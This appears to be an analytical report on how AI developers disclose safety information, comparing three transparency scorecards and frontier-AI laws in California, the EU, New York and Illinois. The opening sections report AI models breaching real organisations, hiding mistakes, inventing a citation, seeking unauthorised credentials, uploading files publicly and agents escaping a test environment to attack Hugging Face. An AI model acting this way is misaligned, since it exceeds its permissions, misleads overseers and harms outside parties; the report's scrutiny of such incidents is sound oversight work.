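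Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest case was three to four months old by then. It would be fairer to measure the delay from the date of discovery, because a company cannot report what it hasn't noticed. Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating in August because of disclosures like this one.

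The six incidents OpenAI published in September are a better test of its openness, since several would probably not have become public otherwise. Scripps News reports that models concealed mistakes, invented a citation, sought credentials without authorisation, uploaded files to the public internet and communicated between environments meant to be separate. Some of the incidents could have been nearly six months old when OpenAI published them. OpenAI also introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and reporting such events, which it described as voluntary because the industry has no common standard.

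A company's incident count depends on how the company defines an incident. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That figure comes from an opponent in court and may include cases that OpenAI had already disclosed or would classify differently. The gap between six and 80 still shows that an incident count means little without a definition. A developer that searches its logs carefully and publishes every minor lapse will also appear less safe than one that barely checks.

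Companies' policies on warning governments also differ. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it aims to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a material risk to public safety that Google has not reduced. This does not firmly commit Google to sharing information, and Google itself assesses whether the conditions are met. Another company answered that it had no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company.

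On 13 October, about 400 scientists called for an international body to keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public. CNA notes that Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who did not sign, has blamed the recent incidents mainly on poor engineering and sees no existential risk in them. A registry would be useful even if LeCun is right, because engineers learn from other people's failures. To let readers compare companies, each entry would need the dates when the incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the public heard of it.

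## How scorecards rank the developers

Few people will compare safety reports line by line, so many rely on scorecards to judge which developers are open or safe. Three recent scorecards rate xAI very differently. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave it 14 points out of 100, the joint lowest score among 13 companies. The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave it a failing grade. But *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) put it among the highest-scoring developers, at about 80%.

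| | Stanford's index | AI Safety Index | AI Transparency Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2025 | July 2026 | December 2025 |
| Coverage | 13 companies, one flagship model each | Nine companies | 50 models |
| What it rates | Openness about building and supplying a model | Safety practice, including openness | Completeness of documentation |
| Criteria | 100 yes-or-no indicators | 37 indicators in six domains | 36 topics in eight weighted sections |
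| Evidence | Companies' own answers or the researchers' search | Public documents and a survey, to 3 June 2026 | Automated web search |
| Who scores | Two researchers for each answer | Seven expert reviewers | Three language models, by majority vote |

### From evidence to score

Stanford University hosts the first index, and researchers from other universities help to run it. Its 100 indicators cover foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which others build products. Of these indicators, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, including data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. Each is worth one point, so a company gets the same credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for publishing its risk test results.

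Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Companies then saw their provisional scores and could correct or add to the evidence, which raised the average score by 9.71 points.

The Future of Life Institute relies much more on judgement. Its staff compile the evidence for each indicator, and the reviewers, who include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, decide how much weight each indicator deserves and give each company a letter grade for each domain they assess. The Institute averages the grades within each domain, then gives the six domains equal weight in the overall score. Safety Frameworks has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten, so an indicator in Safety Frameworks carries, on average, two and a half times as much weight as one in Information Sharing.

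Mamirov and colleagues automated the whole process. For each topic, their system searches the web for model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then label the documentation as detailed, only mentioned or absent, and the system uses the majority label. Safety evaluation makes up 25% of the total score and critical risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, another 20%. Rating 50 models cost less than three dollars. The number of topics is 23 in the paper's text but 36 in its table.

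### The results

Stanford and the Institute both rated eight of the companies.

| Company | Stanford's index | AI Safety Index, overall | Risk Assessment | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ |
| Google | 41 | C (2.01) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 35 | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Meta | 31 | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D- (0.87) | F | D |
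| Mistral | 18 | F (0.33) | F | D- |
| xAI | 14 | F (0.65) | D- | D |

Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage, but only scores of 46 and 31 produce their published mean of 40.69. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The C fits the institute's practice of rounding the other developers' grades down. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, and the institute did not round Anthropic's 2.66 up to a B-.

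The two rankings are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Anthropic is first in both, with Google and OpenAI next. The rankings differ most on DeepSeek, which is fourth of the eight on Stanford's list and seventh on the Institute's. Stanford gave DeepSeek credit for explaining how it built its R1 model, including four of the nine points for computing power, but only one of the five points for risks.

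IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of Stanford's index. The business-software company Writer came second with 72, and AI21 Labs of Israel third with 66. The Institute chose its companies mainly by the capability of their models and included none of these three. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million; most developers keep such costs secret. It also published scores for seven kinds of ordinary risk, such as violent content and leaks of personal data. The scores that Wan and colleagues quote are for Granite 3.0, although the flagship they rated was Granite 3.3. IBM deserves credit for openness, but its 95 doesn't show that it ran the demanding weapons and cyber tests that the frontier developers report.

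For a reader who cares mainly about safety reports, Stanford's totals are less useful than two groups of five indicators, one on risks and one on the safeguards built into the model.

| Company | Risks (of 5) | Safeguards (of 5) | Total score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 5 | 4 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 4 | 35 |
| AI21 Labs | 3 | 3 | 66 |
| Google | 1 | 2 | 41 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 31 |
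| xAI | 0 | 0 | 14 |

On these ten indicators, OpenAI rises from seventh place to joint second with Anthropic, and Google falls well behind both. OpenAI's total score is low largely because it discloses little about data and computing power, where it earned at most three of the 34 points.

### What Stanford found about evaluations

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues point to incentives, since good capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

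Even published results were hard to check. AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests, but only IBM did so for its risk tests, and no company did for tests of safeguards. Releasing these materials is hard for weapons tests, because the questions are best kept private, but much easier for tests of bias or false statements. Five companies named the outside evaluators they had hired to assess risks. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among those that did not.

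No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions in its tests. A model trained on the questions can score well by reproducing memorized answers. This would make it look more dangerous than it is in a test of knowledge about viruses, but safer than it is in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, because it may have learned to refuse those prompts but not similar ones.

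The Future of Life Institute found similar weaknesses half a year later. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. None had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model in the index. Such a trial measures how much a model adds to people's ability to cause harm by comparing those who have its help with those who don't.

### Why the Atlas puts xAI near the top

Part of the difference comes from timing. Stanford scored xAI on Grok 3 and gathered most of its evidence in May and June 2025, whereas the Atlas also covers later models, for which xAI had published cards. But the two scorecards' results differ even for the same model. The Atlas figures here come from its online dashboard, AI Transparency Atlas, as of 3 April 2026.

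| Model and subject | Stanford's index | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, risks | 0 of 5 | 100% |
| Grok 3, safeguards | 0 of 5 | 100% |
| Llama 4, risks | 1 of 5 | 80% |
| Llama 4, safeguards | 0 of 5 | 100% |

Differences in weighting don't explain the gap either. The Atlas gives almost half its points for safety topics, but weighting Stanford's index the same way would push xAI down, because xAI earned nothing there for risks or for safeguards within the model. Of its 14 points, four were for information about the release, six for its rules on model behaviour and acceptable use, two for protections around the model, and two for publishing capability results and naming the supplier of its computing power.

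The rankings differ mainly because the scorecards have different standards for awarding a point. According to its dashboard, the Atlas gives a model full marks for a topic if the documentation contains any information on it, and no marks otherwise. Stanford requires specific content. Meta's Llama 4 card discusses weapons and child safety but gives no results, so it does well under the Atlas's rule and badly under Stanford's.

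Training data is another example. OpenAI wrote in its o3 system card that it had trained the model on public information, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows a score of zero for this answer to the question of how OpenAI acquires data. The Atlas awarded 13 of the 15 points for its data section to GPT-5. The models differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a general statement earns many more points in the Atlas.

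Mamirov and colleagues claim that superficial statements score lower than detailed ones, but under the dashboard's rule, scoring is all-or-nothing. The paper's figures fit the dashboard's rule better. Across all 50 models, developers lost 148 points for missing information on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. Each topic is worth four points, and all three totals are multiples of four, as they would be under all-or-nothing scoring. If the models were scored that way, 37 of the 50 had no documentation on deception, 31 had none on hallucinations and 29 had none on child safety.

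This rule also favours a short report that mentions every topic. Applying the published weights to the dashboard's section scores gives 93.5% for Grok 4 and 87% for GPT-5. xAI's Grok 4 card has seven pages of text, while OpenAI's GPT-5 card reports on the work of over 400 external testers. Both models got full marks for safety evaluation.

Grok 3's perfect score for critical risks remains odd even under a lenient rule. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by the index's researchers, states that xAI shared no information about its models' risks. A web search for Grok 3 may have turned up xAI's later documents on Grok 4, and the language models may have accepted them. A majority vote offers little protection against that kind of error, because the three models in the Atlas read the same search results and one irrelevant passage can lead all three to the same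 error. If each model were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

Stanford's researchers also tested automation. On an average of 13 indicators per company, their program, built on Claude 4, found information that people had missed, and on an average of eight it missed information that people had found. It also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, and the researchers often needed expert knowledge to recognise them. They used the program to search for information, and people did the scoring.

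The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade for reasons that go well beyond documentation. On current harms, reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material and to undress people in photographs. xAI also got an F in existential safety and in governance. It got a D- in Risk Assessment, the domain closest to the contents of a safety report, where Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. One reviewer still found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including weak elicitation and a lack of data on AI research automation. The Atlas has no topic for either, so xAI could not lose points for them there.

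Stanford's standard is therefore more useful for judging what a safety report contains. The Atlas is better at finding gaps. If its generous automated search finds nothing on child safety, the developer has probably published little about it, but a high score is much weaker evidence of thorough documentation. At six cents a model, a regulator could repeat the search after every release.

### One flagship per company

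Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre behind the index, lists the model it scored for each company. It scored OpenAI on o3, so the missing GPT-4.1 card could not lower OpenAI's mark. OpenAI earned a point for publishing risk results at launch.

Stanford chose each developer's flagship as of May 2025 by its cost, capability and effect on society, in consultation with the companies that took part. OpenAI's o3 was the obvious choice on cost and capability, but GPT-4.1 mini was a plausible choice for its effect on society because it was ChatGPT's new default small model. If Stanford had chosen a model without a card, OpenAI could have lost up to the seven points it earned for risks and safeguards, which would have reduced its total from 35 to 28, below Meta and DeepSeek. The loss would probably have been smaller, since some of those points may rest on company-wide policies.

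Flagship scoring hurt xAI because its 14 points were for Grok 3, which was two generations old, counting Grok 4.1, when the index came out in December 2025. xAI had long since published a model card for Grok 4, so the score was correct for Grok 3 but a poor guide to the company's practice at the time.

Google published dangerous-capability results for Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 days after release, but the delay had little effect on its score. Stanford's indicator for risk evaluations requires a company to publish results at release, and Google did not get that point. On that indicator, the delay can have lowered Google's score by only one point out of 100, the same as never publishing the results.

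The AI Safety Index can also miss models released without a safety report. The Future of Life Institute assesses risk testing on current flagship models, and none of its ten Information Sharing indicators directly measures whether each release has a safety report or how soon it appeared. The indicators cover such things as system prompts, descriptions of intended behaviour, incident reporting and positions on regulation. One is whether the company answered the Institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A developer could publish an excellent system card for every model on launch day and still score poorly on Information Sharing. Counting every release, as SemiAnalysis did for Chinese developers, would catch omissions like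 GPT-4.1, though that method has its own distortions.

Scorecards also age quickly. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and any of that autumn's flagship models were released. It publishes two editions a year, so a winter edition should be out soon. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, lists the December 2025 edition as the latest.

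### Has transparency declined?

The average score on Stanford's scorecard was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI announced the 2025 drop as a decline in transparency, noting in the text that the criteria had changed. Most of the 17-point drop comes from a change in which companies were scored.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index in 2025 with an average of 21.5. The nine companies that Stanford scored in both years lost about six points on average, roughly a third of the fall in the overall average. Among these nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral fell from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. The other four lost fewer than ten points each.

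The criteria changed as well. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and altered, split or merged older ones to make the remaining 36. Many indicators became stricter. A company could once earn a point with a vague description of several capabilities, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had deliberately trained for. Some rules became easier, though. Companies need to name only their five largest sources of data, for example, and can earn a point by explaining that another firm holds the information. A company's score may therefore have fallen even if it disclosed as much as before.

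The researchers have better evidence from the nine unchanged indicators, where they could compare a company's answers directly.

| Company | Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of the training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | No disclosure |
| OpenAI | Supplier of computing power | Microsoft Azure | No disclosure |
| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Type of chip and total hours, but not the number of chips |
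| Mistral | Weights of the flagship model | Open | Closed |

AI21 Labs and OpenAI clearly withdrew information. Meta's case is mixed because it replaced one useful figure with another. Mistral made a product decision that reduced outsiders' access, which isn't the same as hiding a fact.

Meta and OpenAI have also cut back some of their safety disclosures. Meta listed the categories of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2, such as help with crime and unqualified medical advice, but published no similar list for Llama 4. OpenAI described in the GPT-4 system card how it enforced its usage rules, with automated detection, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans. Its o3 card contains much less about enforcement.

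These examples support a narrower claim than the headline: between 2024 and 2025, several leading developers stopped publishing specific facts, mostly about how they built their models. The examples don't show how common such withdrawals were or that safety reports became worse across the industry, and they don't cover 2026, the year of Meta's Muse Spark report.

The AI Safety Index also allows a comparison over time, since 35 of its 37 indicators carried over from the previous edition. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, the overall grade fell for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek, rose for Meta, and stayed the same for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. But the two new indicators cover safety incidents and military use, so a company's grade could fall even if what it publishes doesn't change.

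### Companies that prepare their own reports

Stanford CRFM says 30% of the companies it contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers wrote reports for another six. The companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25.

A company writing its own report can find facts that outsiders cannot, and it can disclose new ones. On 59% of the indicators covering data, computing power and other resources, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point. Companies willing to write a report may also be more open to begin with. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as open weights or terms of use. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. That gap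 is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, which suggests that writing the report accounts for a good part of the difference in totals.

Stanford's method thus rewards companies for filling in Stanford's form. The form benefits the public somewhat, because it leads companies to publish facts they had kept private. It included sample answers for the first time in 2025, and IBM copied their format almost throughout. But a low score for a company that did not take part can mean that it hides information, scatters it across many pages, or had no interest in the exercise. Anthropic did not submit a report, but it discussed its provisional scores with the researchers at length and still came fourth.

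Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part and have no score. xAI did not submit a report, but the researchers scored it anyway because they considered it too important to leave out, and it came joint last. A company's absence from the list therefore does not mean that its performance was average.

Participating companies also gave reasons for withholding information. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Google acknowledged withholding information on 30 and sometimes gave specific reasons, including the risk that rivals or attackers could work out its methods by combining several facts. Such answers earn no points, but readers learn that the company withheld the information deliberately.

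The Stanford centre and its parent institute have partnerships with Google and IBM, and one of the index's lead researchers joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. The researchers say that none of this affected the results. They publish the answer and reasoning behind every point, so readers can check for favouritism towards IBM.

### The reviewers' discretion

Readers have less to check in the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and extracts from the reviewers' comments but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that all the reviewers agreed or that some gave a B and others a D.

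Small differences of opinion can decide a letter grade. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. If all seven reviewers grade a domain and one raises OpenAI's grade by a full letter, its average for that domain rises by 0.14 and its overall score by 0.024, about enough to change the published grade. Not every reviewer grades every domain, so the effect of one opinion can be larger. The scores in brackets are therefore more informative than the letters, though the difference between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87 is too small to be meaningful.

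Reviewers can also read the same lack of evidence in different ways. When assessing governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower. The lack of such reports can mean that a company treats critics well or that its critics keep quiet.

Unlike a checklist, an expert using discretion can recognise that a weak test with a long description is still weak. The Atlas cannot do this, and Stanford's index does it only in part. But the grades depend on who sits on the panel. The Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the dangers of AI. A panel of people who consider those dangers remote would probably have graded existential safety, a sixth of the total, quite differently. The Institute acknowledges that reviewers'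 backgrounds shape their judgements and that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves. The other two scorecards have the same verification problem.

### Why the largest developers score alike

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46 on Stanford's index, where scores ranged from 14 to 95. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

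Meta's scores are hard to reconcile with the first half of this explanation. The company lost 29 points in a year and fell from first to last among the six companies that Stanford has scored in every edition, so fear of a poor ranking had at most a weak influence on it.

The second half has more support. The three leaders, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. These customers take on some of a model's risks when they build products on it, so they have reason to ask how it was made. IBM advertises its models on that basis. Customers of the large consumer developers rarely ask about training data, and copyright lawsuits make it risky for those developers to answer. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39, so having business customers is evidently not enough to produce a high score.

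Developers with similar totals can also differ in what they disclose. Google and Amazon finished two points apart but scored differently on 18 of the 100 indicators, with Google alone earning a point on ten and Amazon alone on eight. By contrast, Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI did except two. It missed one because it left out key terms of its programme of rewards for people who report flaws, and the other because its policy on deleting users' data did not make clear what happens to data already in use for training.

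## What the law requires developers to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026 and made part of what companies had promised in 2023 and 2024 a legal duty. Before then, a missing safety report could embarrass a developer in the United States but could not lead to a fine, which is still the case for a low scorecard rank.

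### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of computer arithmetic. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A company's own label doesn't affect whether a model meets this definition, so a statement like OpenAI's in April 2025 that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would have no bearing on its status under the law.

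Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer and has some basic duties. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has many more. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the law covers any developer whose models people in California can use, even if its head office is elsewhere.

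The basic document, called a transparency report, contains little about safety. It lists the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A small company could complete it without running any tests. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework.

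The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from the model's escape from control. This definition excludes most of what outside researchers found in GPT-4.1, such as the reckless portfolio for a retired widow and the encouragement of deluded users. It also excludes child safety, one of the three critical risks in Meta's Llama 4 card.

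A developer must publish before or when it deploys the model, and "deploy" means making the model available to a third party to use, modify or copy. Selling API access and releasing weights both count. The only exception is for third parties who get the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Google gave its "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers, whom the exception wouldn't cover. For a model above the threshold, a 22-day delay like Google's would now break the law.

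The statute is much less strict about content. The developer can put the information in a system card or model card and has to publish only summaries, with no minimum requirements for sample sizes, elicitation or human baselines. Meta's one-sentence conclusion on cyberattacks in the Llama 4 card might just qualify as a summary of results. However, the card's omission of results from the biological and chemical assessments would not meet the requirements, because a large developer has to summarise the results of every catastrophic-risk assessment it made under its framework.

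The law is also weak on updates. A "substantially modified" model needs a new report, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, though it must publish that rule beforehand.

A large developer must now publish its framework, review it yearly and comply with it. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. When Steven Adler complained in 2025 that OpenAI had dropped a testing commitment without drawing attention to it, the company had no legal duty to explain the change. A large developer that did the same today would have to publish its reasons.

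Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore usually tell that something was removed, which was impossible with most 2025 reports. But "trade secrets" is a broad category, and the law provides no routine check on whether a company has applied it too broadly.

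### Incidents, internal models and penalties

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These incident reports and summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

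The legal definition of an incident is narrower than the everyday one. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. Any harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The only other case is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

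The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face may not meet any part of that definition. Nobody was injured, and no one has reported damage anywhere near a billion dollars. OpenAI's agents did break out of their testing environment, but lawyers could dispute whether they deceived OpenAI and whether the episode showed a higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report the best-documented AI accident of the year.

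A large developer that fails to publish a required document, misstates its compliance or doesn't report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Only the state's Attorney General can seek it. The maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue that qualifies a developer as "large". A smaller frontier developer that published nothing would apparently face no fine under this clause.

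### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a lower threshold than the Californian law, and the documentation it requires is mainly for the regulator. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

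Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025. Signatories to its safety chapter give the AI Office a "Model Report" when they release a model with systemic risk. The report covers the evaluations, the safeguards and the company's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The research organisation GovAI (2026) notes that signatories also commit to describing how they intend the model to behave.

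Signatories give the public less than they give the regulator. They publish a summary of the Model Report only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they needn't publish one for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. This exemption resembles OpenAI's second defence of GPT-4.1, that the model didn't surpass o3. The argument is stronger when made to the EU regulator than it was in the press, because the regulator can demand the evidence for the comparison.

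A regulator who reads the full text can study weapons-related tests that no company should publish. Customers, journalists and outside researchers have found many of the faults in these documents, but they see only what the developer chooses to release. In California, by contrast, everyone can read the transparency report, but the state has no routine right to a fuller version.

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer had signed. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance in another way.

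### New York, Illinois and the auditor laws

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California. The biggest practical difference is its shorter deadline for reporting an incident, which is 72 hours. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that large developers there will have to supply their risk summaries in machine-readable form. This would save much of the labour of comparing reports by hand.

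The main new requirement in Illinois is that large developers hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) mentions a single audit in New York, but the law firm's account is more specific and probably more reliable. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells software to governments.

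The auditor checks whether the developer complied with its own framework. If the framework is vague or undemanding, a developer can pass every audit and still run weak tests. A developer that fails an audit under a strict framework might be more cautious than one that passes under a lax framework, so readers will need both the framework and the audit report.

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two Californian bills on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, California will establish "independent verification organizations" and set requirements for their expertise, methods and independence, according to the office of Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote the bill. Developers don't have to hire one, so the title of Ramos's news report, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, overstates what SB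 813 does. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, provided for a public register of AI auditors through which people could also report misconduct. Both laws could help to supply the auditors that Illinois will need from January 2028.

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | The public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use | Report by deployment; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation |
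| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, since August 2025 | Training above 10²⁵ operations (presumption) | AI Office; a summary for the public in some cases | Report by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Training above 10²⁶ operations | The public; Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
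| Illinois SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | As in California | The public; state emergency agency and Attorney General for incidents and audits | Report by deployment; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk; yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| California SB 813, from January 2027 | None, voluntary | Not applicable | None | None |

Legal and vendor sources disagree about when incident reporting starts in Illinois. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 2028 as the start date for reports on models and incidents, with only the ban on false statements and a yearly disclosure of ownership and contacts starting in 2027. The vendor Carahsoft gives 2027 as the start date for incident reporting.

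### Would Llama 4 have needed a report?

SB 53 and the European duties were not yet in force in April 2025, so Meta and OpenAI did not break them. Applying the laws' thresholds to the two companies' releases still shows which models the laws are unlikely to cover.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × tokens. For each token of training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model afterwards. Llama 4 uses only some of its parameters for any one token, so only those "active" ones count. Both released models have 17 billion of them. Meta trained Maverick on 22 trillion tokens and Scout on 40 trillion:

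- Maverick: 6 × (17 × 10⁹) × (22 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations
- Scout: 6 × (17 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations

Scout's training compute is about 1/24 of California's threshold, and Maverick's is about 1/45. Both are also below the threshold for the EU's presumption, Scout by a factor of only about 2.5.

The training time in Meta's model card, 5 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for Scout, allows a rough check. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low precision used for the fastest training. If the chips ran at that speed without a pause, which no real training run achieves, they would perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in total. The conclusion about California therefore doesn't depend on the formula.

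But Meta also trained Maverick to imitate the predictions of a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth. This technique, called distillation, gives the smaller model more information than the text alone. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters and a data mix of more than 30 trillion tokens. If it trained on 30 trillion, Behemoth alone took about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| What counts towards Maverick | Operations | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (California)? |
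|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick's own training | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Plus Behemoth's predictions for all 22 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Plus Behemoth's whole training | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

The middle row is somewhat high, because Meta got most of those predictions as a by-product of training Behemoth. Which row applies depends on the law. SB 53 counts the original run and later modifications to "a preceding foundation model". It doesn't mention teachers, and Maverick isn't a modified Behemoth, so the first row seems right for California. A recital of the EU's Act counts work meant to improve a model before release, and gives the generation of synthetic data as an example. A teacher's predictions are much like synthetic data, so Meta could face a serious dispute in Europe over whether they count toward Maverick's total. It has time to prepare, because models on the market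 before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Even the broadest count of training compute puts Maverick at about half of California's threshold. Behemoth would have had to train on about 57 trillion tokens for Maverick to reach it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered costly models distilled from a frontier model. But the frontier model itself had to be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so Behemoth wouldn't have qualified.

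So if Meta released Llama 4 in California today with the same card, it would probably break no disclosure rule. The same is true of Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and would need about 560 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, 14 times what Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, also falls below the threshold, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. All of these models have open weights, so their developers can't recall them after release.

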